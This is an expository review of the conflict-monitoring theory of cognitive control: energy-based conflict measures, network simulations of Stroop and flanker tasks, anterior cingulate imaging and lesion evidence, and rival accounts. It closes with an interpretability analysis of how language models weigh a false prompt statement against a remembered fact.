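Entropy depends only on the relative activation of the responses, so two faintly active responses would score as high as two strongly active ones. Berlyne dealt with this by multiplying entropy by the average activation. But this method requires a rule for turning activations into probabilities, and Botvinick and colleagues preferred a measure they could compute directly from the units and weights of an existing model.

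They chose Hopfield energy, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982 for analysing recurrent networks. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, print it as

$$E = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two units and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The minus sign turns the negative weight of an inhibitory connection into a positive contribution. If only one of two mutually inhibiting units is active, the product of their activations is zero and so is the energy. It rises only when both are active.

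With two response units and a weight of −1, the energy is simply the product of the two activations, provided that each pair counts once. (The double sum counts every pair in both directions, which doubles all the results and leaves their order unchanged.) The table compares this with Berlyne's measure, using the simplest rule for the probabilities, which is to divide each activation by the total:

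| Activations | Energy | Entropy | Entropy × average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Energy meets Berlyne's requirements, though equal activations give the highest value only for a given total. Three mutually inhibiting units at 0.6 have an energy of 1.08, compared with 0.36 for two. But a single number loses information. The first and last rows of the table have the same energy, although in one case a response has nearly won and in the other both responses are only weakly active.

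Energy is also broader than conflict. When two active units have a positive connection, their joint activity lowers the energy, so the energy of a whole network measures how well the pattern of activity fits the connections. Botvinick and colleagues avoid this complication by measuring energy only within the layer where the alternatives compete. All the connections within that layer are inhibitory.

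Applied literally to the 1990 model, the formula gives zero conflict on every trial because the weight between the two outputs is zero, even though a word slows colour naming in that model. The competition occurs one step later, when the accumulators respond to the difference between the outputs. Blais and colleagues used a feedforward network of the same type and calculated conflict as if the weights between its outputs were −1. The product of the activations then worked well enough as a signal to adjust control.

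So mutual inhibition is not necessary for computing a useful measure of conflict. Without it, however, the weight in the formula no longer corresponds to anything in the network. In the Cohen and Huston model, the two units whose activations are multiplied suppress each other. In the version by Blais and colleagues, the formula measures whether two outputs are active together, and the modellers classify those outputs as incompatible. That classification may be reasonable, since nobody can say "red" and "green" at once, but it comes from knowledge of the task.

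### Conflict in three tasks

In their first study, Botvinick and colleagues added one monitoring unit to each of three published networks. At every step, the simulation set this unit's activity equal to the energy among the competing units. The monitoring unit sent no signals back to the network, so it could not affect the network's behavior. The researchers left the original models' settings alone, so they had no free parameters to tune to get the result they wanted. However, they chose the models, and they acknowledge that all three share the assumptions behind their own theory.

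The Stroop network produced more conflict on incongruent trials than on congruent or neutral ones. Energy initially rose quickly in all three conditions, because both response units move towards a resting level above zero once the initial inhibition ends. The evidence of interference in this model is therefore the difference in energy between conditions, rather than a reading above zero.

Reducing the input from the colour-naming unit made the word interfere more and raised the peak energy on incongruent trials. The argument depends on this result, because if conflict were equally high whatever the strength of control, it could not be used to judge how much control the task needs.

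The second network, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, models word recognition. It has one layer of units for the strokes that make up letters, one for letters and one for four-letter words. Units for different words inhibit one another. Given only the first two letters of a word, the network fills in the rest. The letters FI, for example, excite FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE. These words compete while each excites its own remaining letters, and one word usually comes to dominate.

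The researchers presented 20 randomly chosen words to the network, each once in full and once as a two-letter stem. A full word caused a small, brief rise in energy, since FISH also slightly excites similar words such as FIST. A stem caused a much larger and longer rise. Sometimes the network got stuck with two words tied, which could have inflated the result, so the researchers added inhibition between letters to prevent ties. Energy was still clearly higher for stems.

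This task has no habitual wrong answer for the network to suppress. The network has several acceptable answers, including FIND, and needs time to settle on one. High energy alone therefore does not show that a habit is opposing an instruction.

High energy also doesn't establish literal conflict, which requires separate sources of support. Energy measures only how much the candidate answers compete, not where their support came from. FISH and FIND, for example, both get their initial support from the same two letters, as "penny" and "dime" did from a single component.

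Other researchers have used the measure for this more general kind of competition. In *Conflict monitoring engages the mediofrontal cortex during nonword processing*, Hofmann, Tamm and colleagues (2016) summed the products of activations over pairs of word units in a model of reading to measure how much competition a nonword causes among real words.

The third simulation models mistakes in the Eriksen flanker task, in which people press one button if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S. In an incongruent row such as SSHSS, the surrounding letters, called flankers, correspond to the other button. The network has a unit for each letter in each of three positions, two response units, and three attention units that can favour the left, centre or right position. Random noise affects every unit, so the network sometimes gives the wrong answer.

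Energy was higher and lasted longer on error trials than on correct ones. It began to rise just before the wrong response and peaked shortly after it. Typically, noise activates the wrong response early, and it reaches the threshold before the network has finished processing the letters. As processing continues, the correct response also becomes active, and for a while both are active.

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, examined this timing more closely with the same network. On correct trials, nearly all the conflict came before the response, and processing after the response strengthened the answer already given. The difference in conflict between error and correct trials peaked five processing cycles after the response, which they converted to 80 milliseconds.

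They also found that conflict after an error was greater when the flankers matched the target than when they differed from it. After a mistaken response to HHH, all three letters support the correct response, so its activation recovers quickly and overlaps with that of the wrong response while the wrong response is still strongly active. After a mistake on SHS, the flankers continue to support the wrong response, so the correct one recovers more slowly. Conflict depends on which responses are active at a given moment, so an incongruent stimulus does not always produce more conflict than a congruent one.

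All three simulations measure competition only among the final candidates, so they would miss interference that occurs earlier. C. W. Eriksen and Schultz found such a case in 1979. When T and W require the same button, people still respond more slowly to TWT than to TTT. The responses do not compete, so the delay probably arises while people identify the letters. Botvinick and colleagues leave open whether a conflict monitor would also respond to such interference, or to competition between representations of two tasks.

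### From conflict on one trial to control on the next

In the second study the monitor's output affects the network. After each trial $t$, the simulation uses the energy $E(t)$ to update a control value $C$:

$$C(t+1) = \lambda C(t) + (1-\lambda)\bigl(\alpha E(t) + \beta\bigr)$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ convert energy to a scale that suits the network. A third parameter, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old control value carries over. Control rises for the next trial when conflict is high and falls when conflict is low.

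Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 1, and that control currently stands at 2. If the trial is congruent and produces an energy of 0.1, the next value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7. If it is incongruent and produces 0.3, the next value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 2.1. (The value of $\lambda$ is the one in the flanker simulation; the other numbers are invented.)

For the flanker task, $C$, limited to between 0 and 3, becomes the input to the central attention unit. The three attention inputs total 3, so the two side units split the remainder equally. The example above would give inputs of 0.65, 1.7 and 0.65 after the congruent trial, and 0.45, 2.1 and 0.45 after the incongruent one. Attention is therefore more concentrated on the middle letter after the incongruent trial.

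The model reproduced a result that Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported in 1992. After an incongruent trial, people respond faster and more accurately to another incongruent trial, an effect known as conflict adaptation, but more slowly to a congruent one. The loop accounts for both changes because tighter attention to the centre reduces the flankers' influence, whether they would have helped or hurt. A general increase in effort would be expected to speed up responses on both kinds of trial.

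The Stroop simulation used data from Tzelgov, Henik and Berger (1992), who varied how often colour words appeared among neutral stimuli. Congruent and incongruent trials each made up 12.5, 25 or 37.5 per cent of the total. As both became more common, people showed less interference, but the benefit from congruent words did not change reliably.

In the simulation, $C$ set the input to the colour-naming unit. Each incongruent trial raised this input a little, and a block with many such trials kept it high. The network then showed less interference, while the benefit from congruent words changed much less, as in the human data. Usher and Cohen had already simulated the same experiment by adjusting the task representation by hand. The 2001 model added a mechanism that makes the adjustment based on the network's own activity.

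Here $\lambda$ was 0.95, so the latest trial contributed only 5 per cent of the new value, and its influence took about 14 trials to fall by half. In the flanker simulation, the latest trial contributed 50 per cent. Blais and colleagues compare $\lambda$ to the length of a memory, since a high value preserves the history of many trials and a low one makes the previous trial dominate. The only obvious reason for the memory to be so much longer in one task than in the other is that the two experiments measured effects over different spans.

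The last simulation concerns how people slow down after errors. Laming (1968) had people decide which of two standard lines a presented line resembled. Their mistakes were faster than their average response. Just after a mistake, they were slower and more accurate than usual, then gradually returned to normal over the next few trials.

For this task, Botvinick and colleagues used a network that Usher and McClelland had published in 1995. It has two inputs and two mutually inhibiting responses, and a unit that excites both responses equally before the stimulus arrives. When this excitation is strong, both responses start close to the threshold, so the network answers quickly and makes more mistakes. Botvinick and colleagues gave $\alpha$ a negative value, so that conflict reduced this excitation. Errors usually produced high conflict, so the network became slower and more accurate after them.

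The model also matched a less familiar pattern in Laming's data, in which response times on nearby trials tend to be similar and the similarity fades as the trials get further apart. The loop produces this pattern because control changes gradually and correct trials differ in conflict too. If control responded only to mistakes, the pattern would need a separate explanation. The model predicts that people will also slow down after a correct response that involved a lot of conflict, such as a response to a badly degraded image.

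These are good qualitative matches, but the second study had more freedom to fit the data than the first. The researchers fitted $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each task and made small changes to two of the underlying networks, although they report that the general patterns did not depend on the exact values. They also measured conflict differently across tasks, adding up the energy over the whole trial in the flanker and line-judgement simulations but taking its value at the moment of response in the Stroop simulation. The study shows that a loop of this kind is sufficient to produce the three effects, but not that people use one.

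### Conflict, monitor and controller

The full model contains conflict among the responses, a monitor that measures it, and a controller that changes how the network processes the next stimulus. Each can be present or absent independently of the others, although the term "conflict processing" could easily be applied to any of them.

Replacing the word GREEN with a row of Xs removes the conflict, so the network names the red ink faster and the monitor's activity is lower. Over a series of such trials, the loop would also weaken control, so a later incongruent word would interfere more than usual.

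If an experimenter instead removed the monitor and held the input to the colour-naming unit at a fixed level, incongruent words would still slow the network down. Two responses would still suppress each other, and anyone with access to the activations could still calculate the energy. But the network would no longer adjust from trial to trial, so conflict adaptation, the effect of trial frequency and the slowing after errors would disappear. Botvinick and colleagues make a corresponding prediction about people with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, the brain region they identify with the monitor. Yeung and colleagues point out that the experimenter measures the level of conflict in the model rather than setting it.

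Cutting the link from the monitor to the controller would have the same effect on behaviour. The monitor would still register conflict, but its output would not affect the next trial. The networks in the first study work this way. A system that never adjusts may therefore lack a monitor, or it may have one whose output doesn't reach a controller, and only examining its internal activity could distinguish the two.

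Removing the task demand units would be more drastic, because the habit would then usually override the instruction, as it would in the 1990 network. That network had top-down control without a monitor, so such control does not depend on detecting conflict. Detection matters when the network has to adjust the strength of that control itself.

Blais and colleagues show that the monitor and the controller are separable. In the experiments they considered, some words usually appear in the colour they name and others usually in a different one, while half the trials in the whole list are congruent. People show a larger Stroop effect for the words that are usually congruent. A controller that strengthens the entire colour pathway should have trouble producing this difference, because it treats all the colours alike.

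They simulated 1,000 randomly ordered lists. With control over the whole pathway, the Stroop effect (the difference between incongruent and congruent trials) was nearly the same for the mostly congruent words (164.2 cycles) and the mostly incongruent ones (163.5). They then changed the controller so that conflict adjusted only the connection to the colour that had just appeared. The effect became 191.5 cycles for the mostly congruent words and 161.3 for the mostly incongruent ones. Conflict was measured the same way in both versions.

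Their second result is that two different control mechanisms can produce nearly the same behaviour. They varied the proportion of congruent trials across the whole list, as in the experiments that the 2001 Stroop simulation was meant to explain. Raising it from 25 to 75 per cent increased the Stroop effect by 42.0 cycles with pathway control and by 43.1 with control over individual colours. The 2001 model's match to the frequency effect therefore supports some adjustment to experience, but does not show that the system strengthens its representation of the whole task.

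The monitor in the 2001 model passes on a single number, the amount of conflict, without identifying which responses competed or what would help. In the Stroop network, the designers connected this signal to the colour-naming unit, so conflict strengthens colour naming. In the flanker network, they connected it so that conflict focuses attention on the centre. Botvinick and colleagues assume that the task instructions determine beforehand what control should act on. They explain how a system could adjust the strength of control, but part of the homunculus remains, because something outside the network still has to interpret the instructions, as in the 1990 model.

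In these simulations, the program calculates the energy with the formula and assigns the result to the monitoring unit; the network's own units do not compute it. Botvinick and colleagues say they have not modelled a mechanism for this, though they see no obstacle in principle. One possibility is a set of detector units, each activated when a particular pair of incompatible units is active. Another is a shared pool of inhibitory units that all the competing units excite. The pool's total activity would peak higher when more than one competing unit is active, so the monitor would only need to measure that activity.

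If a researcher can calculate a conflict score from a network's activations, the information is available to an observer. To show that the network itself monitors conflict, the researcher would also have to find a part of it that carries this information and show that changing that part alters later processing.

Conflict can also be monitored without using energy. Botvinick and colleagues mention that in some feedforward networks the activity of the strongest output can be read as a probability, so a low maximum could indicate conflict. They also describe a neural network that Pomerleau used in 1992 to steer a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, its output units formed a single smooth hump of activity around one steering direction. At a fork, the units for both roads' directions became active, so the output no longer resembled a single hump. Pomerleau measured the distance between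 the actual output and the nearest single-hump pattern, and took a large distance to mean that the network needed steering guidance from outside.

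## Evidence from the anterior cingulate cortex and rival explanations

In the 2001 simulations, a program calculates the energy and passes the result to the monitoring unit. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that part of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) does a similar job in the brain, a proposal that experiments can test. The ACC lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, next to the band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

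Researchers had reported activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) during tasks involving language, memory, imagery and movement, and Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the common factor was conflict. Naming the ink colour of an incongruent word activates the ACC more than naming that of a congruent one. Thinking of a verb to go with a noun also activates it more than repeating the noun, since several verbs would fit. In 1994 Raichle and colleagues found that the verb task stopped producing detectable ACC activity once people had rehearsed their answers to a list of nouns, and that a new list restored it. Conflict can explain this result, because practice leaves one answer dominant. But practice also makes the task easier in other ways, so later experiments had to isolate conflict from those other changes.

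### Imaging tests of the theory

Most of these experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event that causes it, so fMRI shows roughly where activity occurred but little about how it changed during a trial.

Earlier recordings had suggested that the ACC detects mistakes. In 1998 Cameron Carter, Botvinick and others tested whether it also responds to conflict when people answer correctly. Thirteen people saw pairs of letters and pressed one button when an X followed an A and another button for every other pair. The A–X pair made up 70 per cent of trials, so pressing its button became the dominant response. Any other letter after an A created conflict because the A had prepared people to press that button. An X after any other letter also created conflict because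 an X usually required that button. Pairs with neither an A first nor an X second were just as rare but involved little conflict.

On correct trials, the ACC was more active for the two conflicting kinds of pair. It was also more active when people made mistakes, which the researchers made more likely by removing 90 per cent of the pixels from the letters in some blocks. Botvinick and colleagues emphasise that both effects occurred in the same area, because a region that only detected mistakes should not respond more strongly on some correct trials than on others. But overlap in a brain scan is fairly weak evidence for a single mechanism. Each point in the image covers a few millimetres of tissue and a great many neurons, some of which could respond to errors and others to conflict.

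A region that strengthens attention would also be active on difficult trials. To test whether the ACC detects conflict or exerts control, Botvinick and others scanned people in 1999 while they performed a flanker task with arrows. Because of conflict adaptation, an incongruent trial involves stronger control and less conflict when it follows another incongruent trial than when it follows a congruent one. The ACC should therefore be more active in the first case if it exerts control, and in the second if it detects conflict.

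In the 1999 experiment, the anterior cingulate was more active on incompatible trials that followed compatible (congruent) ones, where conflict was high and attentional selection weak. Botvinick and colleagues predict this pattern in their 2001 paper but then report more activity after incompatible trials, "when control was relatively weak". That contradicts their own account, in which control is stronger after incompatible trials, so "incompatible" is almost certainly a slip for "compatible". Kerns (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, also describes the 1999 result as greater activity after compatible trials, and found the same pattern in the Stroop task.

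Carter, Macdonald and colleagues instead varied control in *Parsing executive processes* by changing how often each kind of Stroop trial appeared. When most trials are congruent, control is weak and an incongruent trial produces more conflict. ACC activity rose in this condition, but not when control was already engaged and conflict was lower. This counts against the idea that the ACC supplies the control.

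Kerns then tested the next link in the loop, from the monitor to the controller. Twenty-three people named ink colours in the scanner. When two incongruent trials came in a row, the ACC was more active during the first if the person responded quickly rather than slowly to the second. A quick response suggests a large adjustment. An area in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, was more active during the quick responses. Many researchers believe that this part of the brain carries out control. ACC activity on one trial also predicted activity in the prefrontal area on the next.

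The correlation remained after Kerns removed the variation that both areas shared with a region in the temporal lobe, so a general rise in engagement does not obviously explain it. Kerns acknowledges that a third area could still drive both. The data also do not show how an ACC signal would reach the right representation. Kerns favours the view that the signal changes the strength of representations in the prefrontal cortex while other mechanisms determine their content, roughly as in the 2001 model.

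The theory also implies that a response can become prepotent within a single session if people make it often enough. *A computational model of anterior cingulate function in speeded response tasks* (Jones, Cho and colleagues, 2002) modelled imaging data from 14 people who classified letters. In one task, people pressed a different button for each of two kinds of stimulus. In two others, they pressed a button for one kind, the target, and did nothing for the other. The target was common in one of these tasks and rare in the other. In all three tasks, the ACC was more active for whichever kind made up 17 per cent of trials. It showed no such difference when both kinds were equally common.

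When there is only one button, the source of conflict isn't obvious. The model has two mutually inhibiting decision units at a stage before the overt response, so pressing and not pressing can compete there. Calculated conflict was higher on rare trials in all three tasks. Locating the competition before the response is reasonable, but it makes the theory more flexible, because the modellers choose the stage at which to look for competition.

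### The brain potential that follows mistakes

Scalp electrodes can track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, though they locate it less precisely than a scanner does. They record a negative change in voltage, called the error-related negativity, that begins around the time of a mistake and peaks roughly 100 milliseconds later. Several kinds of evidence point to the ACC as its most likely source.

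The usual explanation was that the brain compares the response with the correct one and registers a mismatch. Yeung and colleagues argue that conflict alone is a sufficient explanation. In their flanker simulations, the late activation of the correct response makes conflict peak at about the right time. The simulations also show that conflict after the response can reliably identify mistakes. A conflict monitor therefore needs only the current activity of the responses, not a separate record of which one was correct.

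People correct their mistakes faster than they can report them. In a 2002 study by Rabbitt, young adults took about 700 milliseconds to signal their mistakes and missed about a fifth of them, but they took only about 250 milliseconds to correct them. In earlier work, some corrections came within 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for a reaction to the mistake, so the correct response must already have been under way. Gehring and Fencsik found more direct evidence in 1999 by recording muscle activity from both hands during the flanker task. The wrong response and its correction overlapped in time, and the error-related potential coincided with the overlap.

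Critics of the conflict explanation pointed out that no similar potential follows correct responses to incongruent stimuli, although these also involve conflict. Yeung and colleagues reply that conflict on correct trials occurs almost entirely before the response, so researchers had been looking at the wrong time. They link this earlier conflict to a negative potential called the N2, which also precedes the response, and their new experiment confirmed the model's predictions about both potentials. The flanker simulations also reproduce another finding that had seemed hard for the conflict explanation to account for, that the error-related potential is larger after mistakes on congruent trials than after mistakes on incongruent ones.

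These results are impressive for a model that was not built to explain them, but they do not rule out a comparison process. The size of the potential also varies with how accurate people think their response was, which is consistent with both accounts. A related potential appears when people learn from feedback that they were wrong, by which time competition between the responses should be over. Yeung and colleagues limit their explanation to the potential that immediately follows a response.

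### Time, outcomes and the value of control

Incongruent trials take longer than congruent ones, and this alone could make the ACC look more active on them. The fMRI signal adds up neural activity over several seconds. If ACC neurons were equally active throughout every decision, a 700-millisecond decision would produce a larger signal than a 600-millisecond one, whatever the reason for the delay. Tests based on the preceding trial have the same weakness. In Kerns's data, incongruent trials produced more ACC activity after a congruent trial than after an incongruent one, but they were also 56 milliseconds slower.

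Grinband and colleagues argued in 2011 that activity in the anterior cingulate region reflects time spent on a task rather than conflict. They found that slow congruent trials activated the region more than fast incongruent ones, and that the difference in activity between the two conditions disappeared when response times were equal. Activity also increased the longer a flickering checkerboard stayed on the screen, although this task involved no competing responses.

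In a reply published the same year, Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick argued that the conflict model predicts the response-time results, because noise can activate the wrong response even on a congruent trial and the resulting conflict slows the response. The reply is fair, but if conflict and time on task rise and fall together, much of the imaging evidence cannot distinguish between them. Conflict does not easily explain the checkerboard result, and time on task does not easily explain the error-related potential, which appears at a definite moment after responses that are often faster than average.

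An earlier proposal contains elements of both explanations. Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber, in *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task*, suggest that ACC activity reflects the expected cost of a decision. In their model, evidence builds up over time, and waiting reduces the chance of a mistake but has a cost of its own. For a task in which every response has the same time cost, the expected cost of responding at time $t$ is

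$$C(t) = \sum_i p_i(t)\,\bigl[1 - p_i(t)\bigr] + \kappa t$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the current probability of response $i$ and $\kappa$ is the cost of each unit of time. The model responds when this sum reaches its minimum.

With two possible responses, the first term equals $2p_1p_2$. This has the same form as the Hopfield energy of two units that inhibit each other with a weight of −1, except that probabilities replace activations. The second term is time on task. So a quantity with a different purpose, deciding when to respond, can behave much like conflict. Mozer and colleagues fitted the average response times and error rates, and the effects of recent trials, in a letter task with rare and common stimuli. They accept that the imaging data from that task are consistent with both their account and conflict monitoring.

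Alexander and Brown proposed in 2011 that the anterior cingulate cortex learns to predict the outcomes of actions and responds most when an expected outcome fails to occur. This would explain its response to mistakes, which are usually unexpected, and to incongruent stimuli, which evoke predictions for more than one response, some of which will not come true. The best evidence for their account comes from tasks in which people usually fail, where a correct outcome can activate the region more than a mistake does. It is not obvious how conflict between responses could produce that reversal.

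A defender of conflict monitoring can reply that surprise and conflict may both affect the ACC, and that the outcome account can explain the Stroop results only if the predictions for two responses are active together. The outcome account therefore challenges the conflict-monitoring explanation of what the ACC does, but keeps the idea that an incongruent stimulus activates two incompatible possibilities.

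Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen took a broader view in 2013. They proposed that the ACC estimates how worthwhile different amounts and kinds of control would be. The expected value of a control signal is the average value of the outcomes it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, minus the cost of the control itself:

$$EVC(c, s) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid c, s)\,V(o_i) - Cost(c)$$

Here $c$ is the control signal, $s$ is the current situation, and $V(o_i)$ is the value of outcome $o_i$.

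Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 10 points, weak control deducts 1 point and strong control deducts 2. If weak control gives 80 per cent correct answers on incongruent trials and strong control gives 95 per cent, the expected values are 7 and 7.5, so strong control is better. If the rates on congruent trials are 97 and 99 per cent, the expected values are 8.7 and 7.9, so weak control is better. Conflict helps to distinguish these situations. But the same amount of conflict could justify more effort when the reward is large and giving up when it is small, whereas in the 2001 Stroop simulation more conflict always leads to more control.

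Botvinick and Cohen also co-wrote the 2001 paper, and this theory keeps conflict monitoring as one part of a larger process. It explains why rewards and effort, as well as conflict, affect ACC activity. This breadth also makes the theory difficult to test, because an experimenter who observes more activity can often attribute it to a higher reward, greater effort or a greater need for control, unless the experiment sets each of these separately.

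### Brain damage and single neurons

Imaging can show that ACC activity accompanies conflict, but not that behaviour depends on it. If the ACC contains the only conflict monitor, damage to it should leave interference intact but eliminate the adjustments people normally make after conflict.

In 2005, Fellows and Farah tested four people with damage to the dorsal (upper) part of the ACC. The patients adjusted normally when the researchers varied the amount of conflict in a Stroop task and in a task that required withholding responses, and they slowed down after mistakes as other people do. The sample was small, and an intact part of the region might have compensated, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. In 2007, however, di Pellegrino and colleagues found reduced conflict adaptation in people with damage further forward in the ACC, which only partly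 matches the area that the imaging studies had identified.

Sheth and colleagues reported the most favourable evidence in 2012. They studied people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who were about to have surgery that destroys a small part of the dorsal ACC. Before the surgeons destroyed this tissue, the researchers recorded from single neurons in it while the patients performed a task with conflicting numbers. The neurons fired more when there was more interference, and their firing also depended on the preceding trial. After the operation, the patients could still do the task but no longer showed conflict adaptation. The 2001 model predicts a similar result when its monitor is removed. However, the study involved few patients, and surgery can have other effects on performance.

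Earlier recordings from monkeys gave less support to the conflict-monitoring account. In 2003, Ito and colleagues found ACC neurons that responded to mistakes and rewards in a task where monkeys had to cancel a planned eye movement, but none that signalled conflict. Differences in species, task or recording site might explain the discrepancy.

Fu and colleagues (2022) recorded individual neurons in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The recordings came from the medial frontal cortex, which includes the dorsal ACC and a neighbouring motor area, during a Stroop task and a second conflict task. Some neurons responded to conflict, some to errors and some to how probable conflict was, and the three kinds were mixed together. Some responded in only one task and others in both. Their combined activity carried information about conflict that applied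 across tasks as well as information specific to each task.

The researchers also found neurons whose activity after a response reflected the conflict that had just occurred, and linked this activity to changes in the estimated probability of conflict. This supports the idea that the brain uses past conflict to prepare for later trials. The findings don't support the view that the ACC measures a single quantity, because the signals are distributed and mixed, and the neighbouring motor area carries them too. In an earlier study, the same group found that error signals appeared in that motor area before they appeared in the ACC.

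### Why conflict adaptation need not involve monitoring

Conflict adaptation is consistent with a monitor, because people seem to register the conflict on one trial and prepare for it on the next. Simpler kinds of memory can also produce this pattern.

A flanker task with the letters H and S has only four stimuli: HHH, SSS, SHS and HSH. An incongruent stimulus can be an exact repeat only if the previous stimulus was also incongruent, and in a random sequence half of those will be repeats. The same holds for congruent stimuli that follow congruent ones. If people respond 40 milliseconds faster to an exact repeat and nothing else carries over between trials, incongruent trials will be 20 milliseconds faster on average after incongruent trials than after congruent ones, and congruent trials will be 20 milliseconds slower. Exact repeats can therefore produce the full pattern of conflict adaptation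 without any change in control.

Mayr, Awh and Laurey showed in 2003 that this was a real problem. The adaptation in their flanker data disappeared when they left out trials that repeated the preceding stimulus. It was also absent in a second experiment, which alternated between horizontal and vertical arrows so that no stimulus could repeat the one before it.

Kerns responded by analysing only Stroop trials that repeated neither the colour nor the word of the preceding trial. Participants still responded to incongruent trials 56 milliseconds faster after incongruent trials than after congruent ones. On congruent trials, the preceding trial changed response times by only 1.4 milliseconds, which Kerns attributes to congruent words providing little benefit. Exact repetition therefore can't explain all conflict adaptation.

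James Schmidt and colleagues have also objected that people learn which response usually goes with each word. If a Stroop experiment has four colours and half the trials are congruent, the word RED appears in red ink on half its trials and in each other colour on only a sixth. People can learn that RED usually means saying "red" without noticing any conflict. If they rely more on such pairings after a trial that fits them, the word will have more influence after congruent trials and less after incongruent ones. Weissman, Jiang and Egner found in 2014 that adaptation can survive in some tasks when the design removes both repeated features and unequal pairings, so learned pairings cannot explain all adaptation. But adaptation is evidence for control only in experiments that remove both.

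The effect of trial frequency has the same weakness. In Blais and colleagues' simulated lists, a list with 75 per cent congruent trials shows each word 27 times in its own colour and three times in each of the others. A list with 25 per cent congruent trials shows each word nine times in every colour. Words therefore help predict the response only in the first list. People could show a larger Stroop effect in that list because they have learned to use the words, without measuring conflict.

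The same doubt applies to the larger Stroop effect that Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels reported in 2003 for mostly congruent words within a single list. The 2001 model cannot reproduce this effect. Blais and colleagues repaired the model by adding control over individual colours. Their version still uses a conflict monitor, but the human effect doesn't clearly require one. In the lists they simulated, the word BLUE appears 27 times in red ink and nine times in blue, so a person could learn that BLUE usually goes with saying "red" and respond faster to that incongruent pair.

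Blais and colleagues consider a related explanation, that people process frequent combinations of word and colour faster. They reject it as a complete account because Jacoby and colleagues, using a statistical method to separate the contributions of the word and the colour, found that the manipulation changed only the word's contribution. This is a reasonable argument against a general benefit for frequent stimuli, but a weaker one against learned pairings between words and responses, which would also work through the word. The finding also fits slightly awkwardly with the repaired model, which adjusts the processing of colours.

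Both versions of the model also have difficulty explaining the effect of repeated stimuli. Excluding repeats from the analysis leaves conflict adaptation unchanged in the version with control over the whole pathway, but eliminates it in the version with control over individual colours. By 2007, evidence from people suggested that excluding repeats reduces the effect without eliminating it. Blais and colleagues report that a preliminary model with both kinds of control produced this result.

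They also proposed a test of the ACC itself. If conflict drives the adjustment for individual items, then within a single list the ACC should respond more strongly to an incongruent trial when its word usually appears in the matching colour. If control acts on the whole pathway, there should be no such difference. A positive result would be more informative than more evidence that people adapt, but response time and surprise could still explain it, since seeing that word in another colour is also unexpected.

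### Competing responses and a dedicated monitor

The conflict-monitoring theory makes two claims, and one could be true even if the other is false. One is that incompatible responses can be active at the same time. The evidence for this is strong, and most of it does not depend on what the ACC does. Muscles in both hands become active during a single flanker trial, and people begin to correct some mistakes too quickly for the correction to be a new decision. Even if learned pairings explained every case of conflict adaptation, an incongruent word would still interfere with naming the ink colour. However, a slow response alone doesn't prove that responses competed, because the delay can arise earlier, while people are identifying the stimulus.

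The evidence is weaker for the claim that the brain has a dedicated monitor for such competition. There is good evidence that neurons in the medial frontal cortex carry information about conflict, and some evidence that later adjustments depend on them. But neurons in the same region also respond to errors and expected demands, and people with damage there can sometimes adjust normally. Botvinick and colleagues themselves treated conflict as one of several events to which the ACC responds, and Kerns mentions pain as another. A general system for evaluating performance, with conflict as one of its inputs, fits the evidence better than a detector that responds only to conflict.

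## Remembered facts against statements in the prompt

For a language model, a prompt containing a false statement followed by a question about it resembles an incongruent Stroop stimulus. One example is "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. The model can repeat London from the prompt or answer Warsaw, which it learned in training. If separate parts of the network support the two answers, those parts are the closest equivalent in a transformer to the two pathways that meet at the response units of the 1990 Stroop network.

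The match with the Stroop task is inexact because the prompt doesn't specify which city the model should give. A model that answers "London" may be treating the statement as a new fact or just copying a word that fits.

### A contest between two capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, giving 62,992 prompts. They tested the GPT-2 and Pythia model families and counted how often each model named the city in the prompt or the capital it remembered. Pythia's training text is public, so they could also count how often each country and city appears in it.

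Pythia-1.4b gave the real capital more often for countries that appeared more often in its training text. It was less likely to repeat the city named in the prompt when that city was a well-known capital such as Beijing than when it was an obscure one such as Palikir. Remembered answers became more frequent as model size increased, at first mainly for the countries mentioned most often and then for rarer ones.

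To find the parts of the network responsible, Yu and colleagues measured how much each attention head favours one city over the other. At the last position in the prompt, head $h$ adds a vector $o_h$ to the residual stream. Every token in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector $u$, which the model uses to convert the final residual stream into that token's logit. The head's direct contribution to the difference between the two logits is

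$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{prompt}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{memory}}$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose, with invented vectors of only three entries, that the head adds (2, −1, 1), that London's vector is (1, 0, 1) and that Warsaw's is (1, 1, 0). The head then adds 3 to London's logit and 1 to Warsaw's, so it increases London's lead by 2. A negative result would favour Warsaw. The calculation leaves out layer normalisation and any effect the head has through later layers.

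$\Delta_h$ also doesn't distinguish between raising one token's logit and lowering the other's. A head that adds 3 to Warsaw's logit and a head that subtracts 3 from London's both have a $\Delta_h$ of −3, but they can lead to different outputs. If the logits start at 5 for London, 3.5 for "the" and 3 for Warsaw, the first head makes Warsaw the most probable token, while the second makes "the" the most probable.

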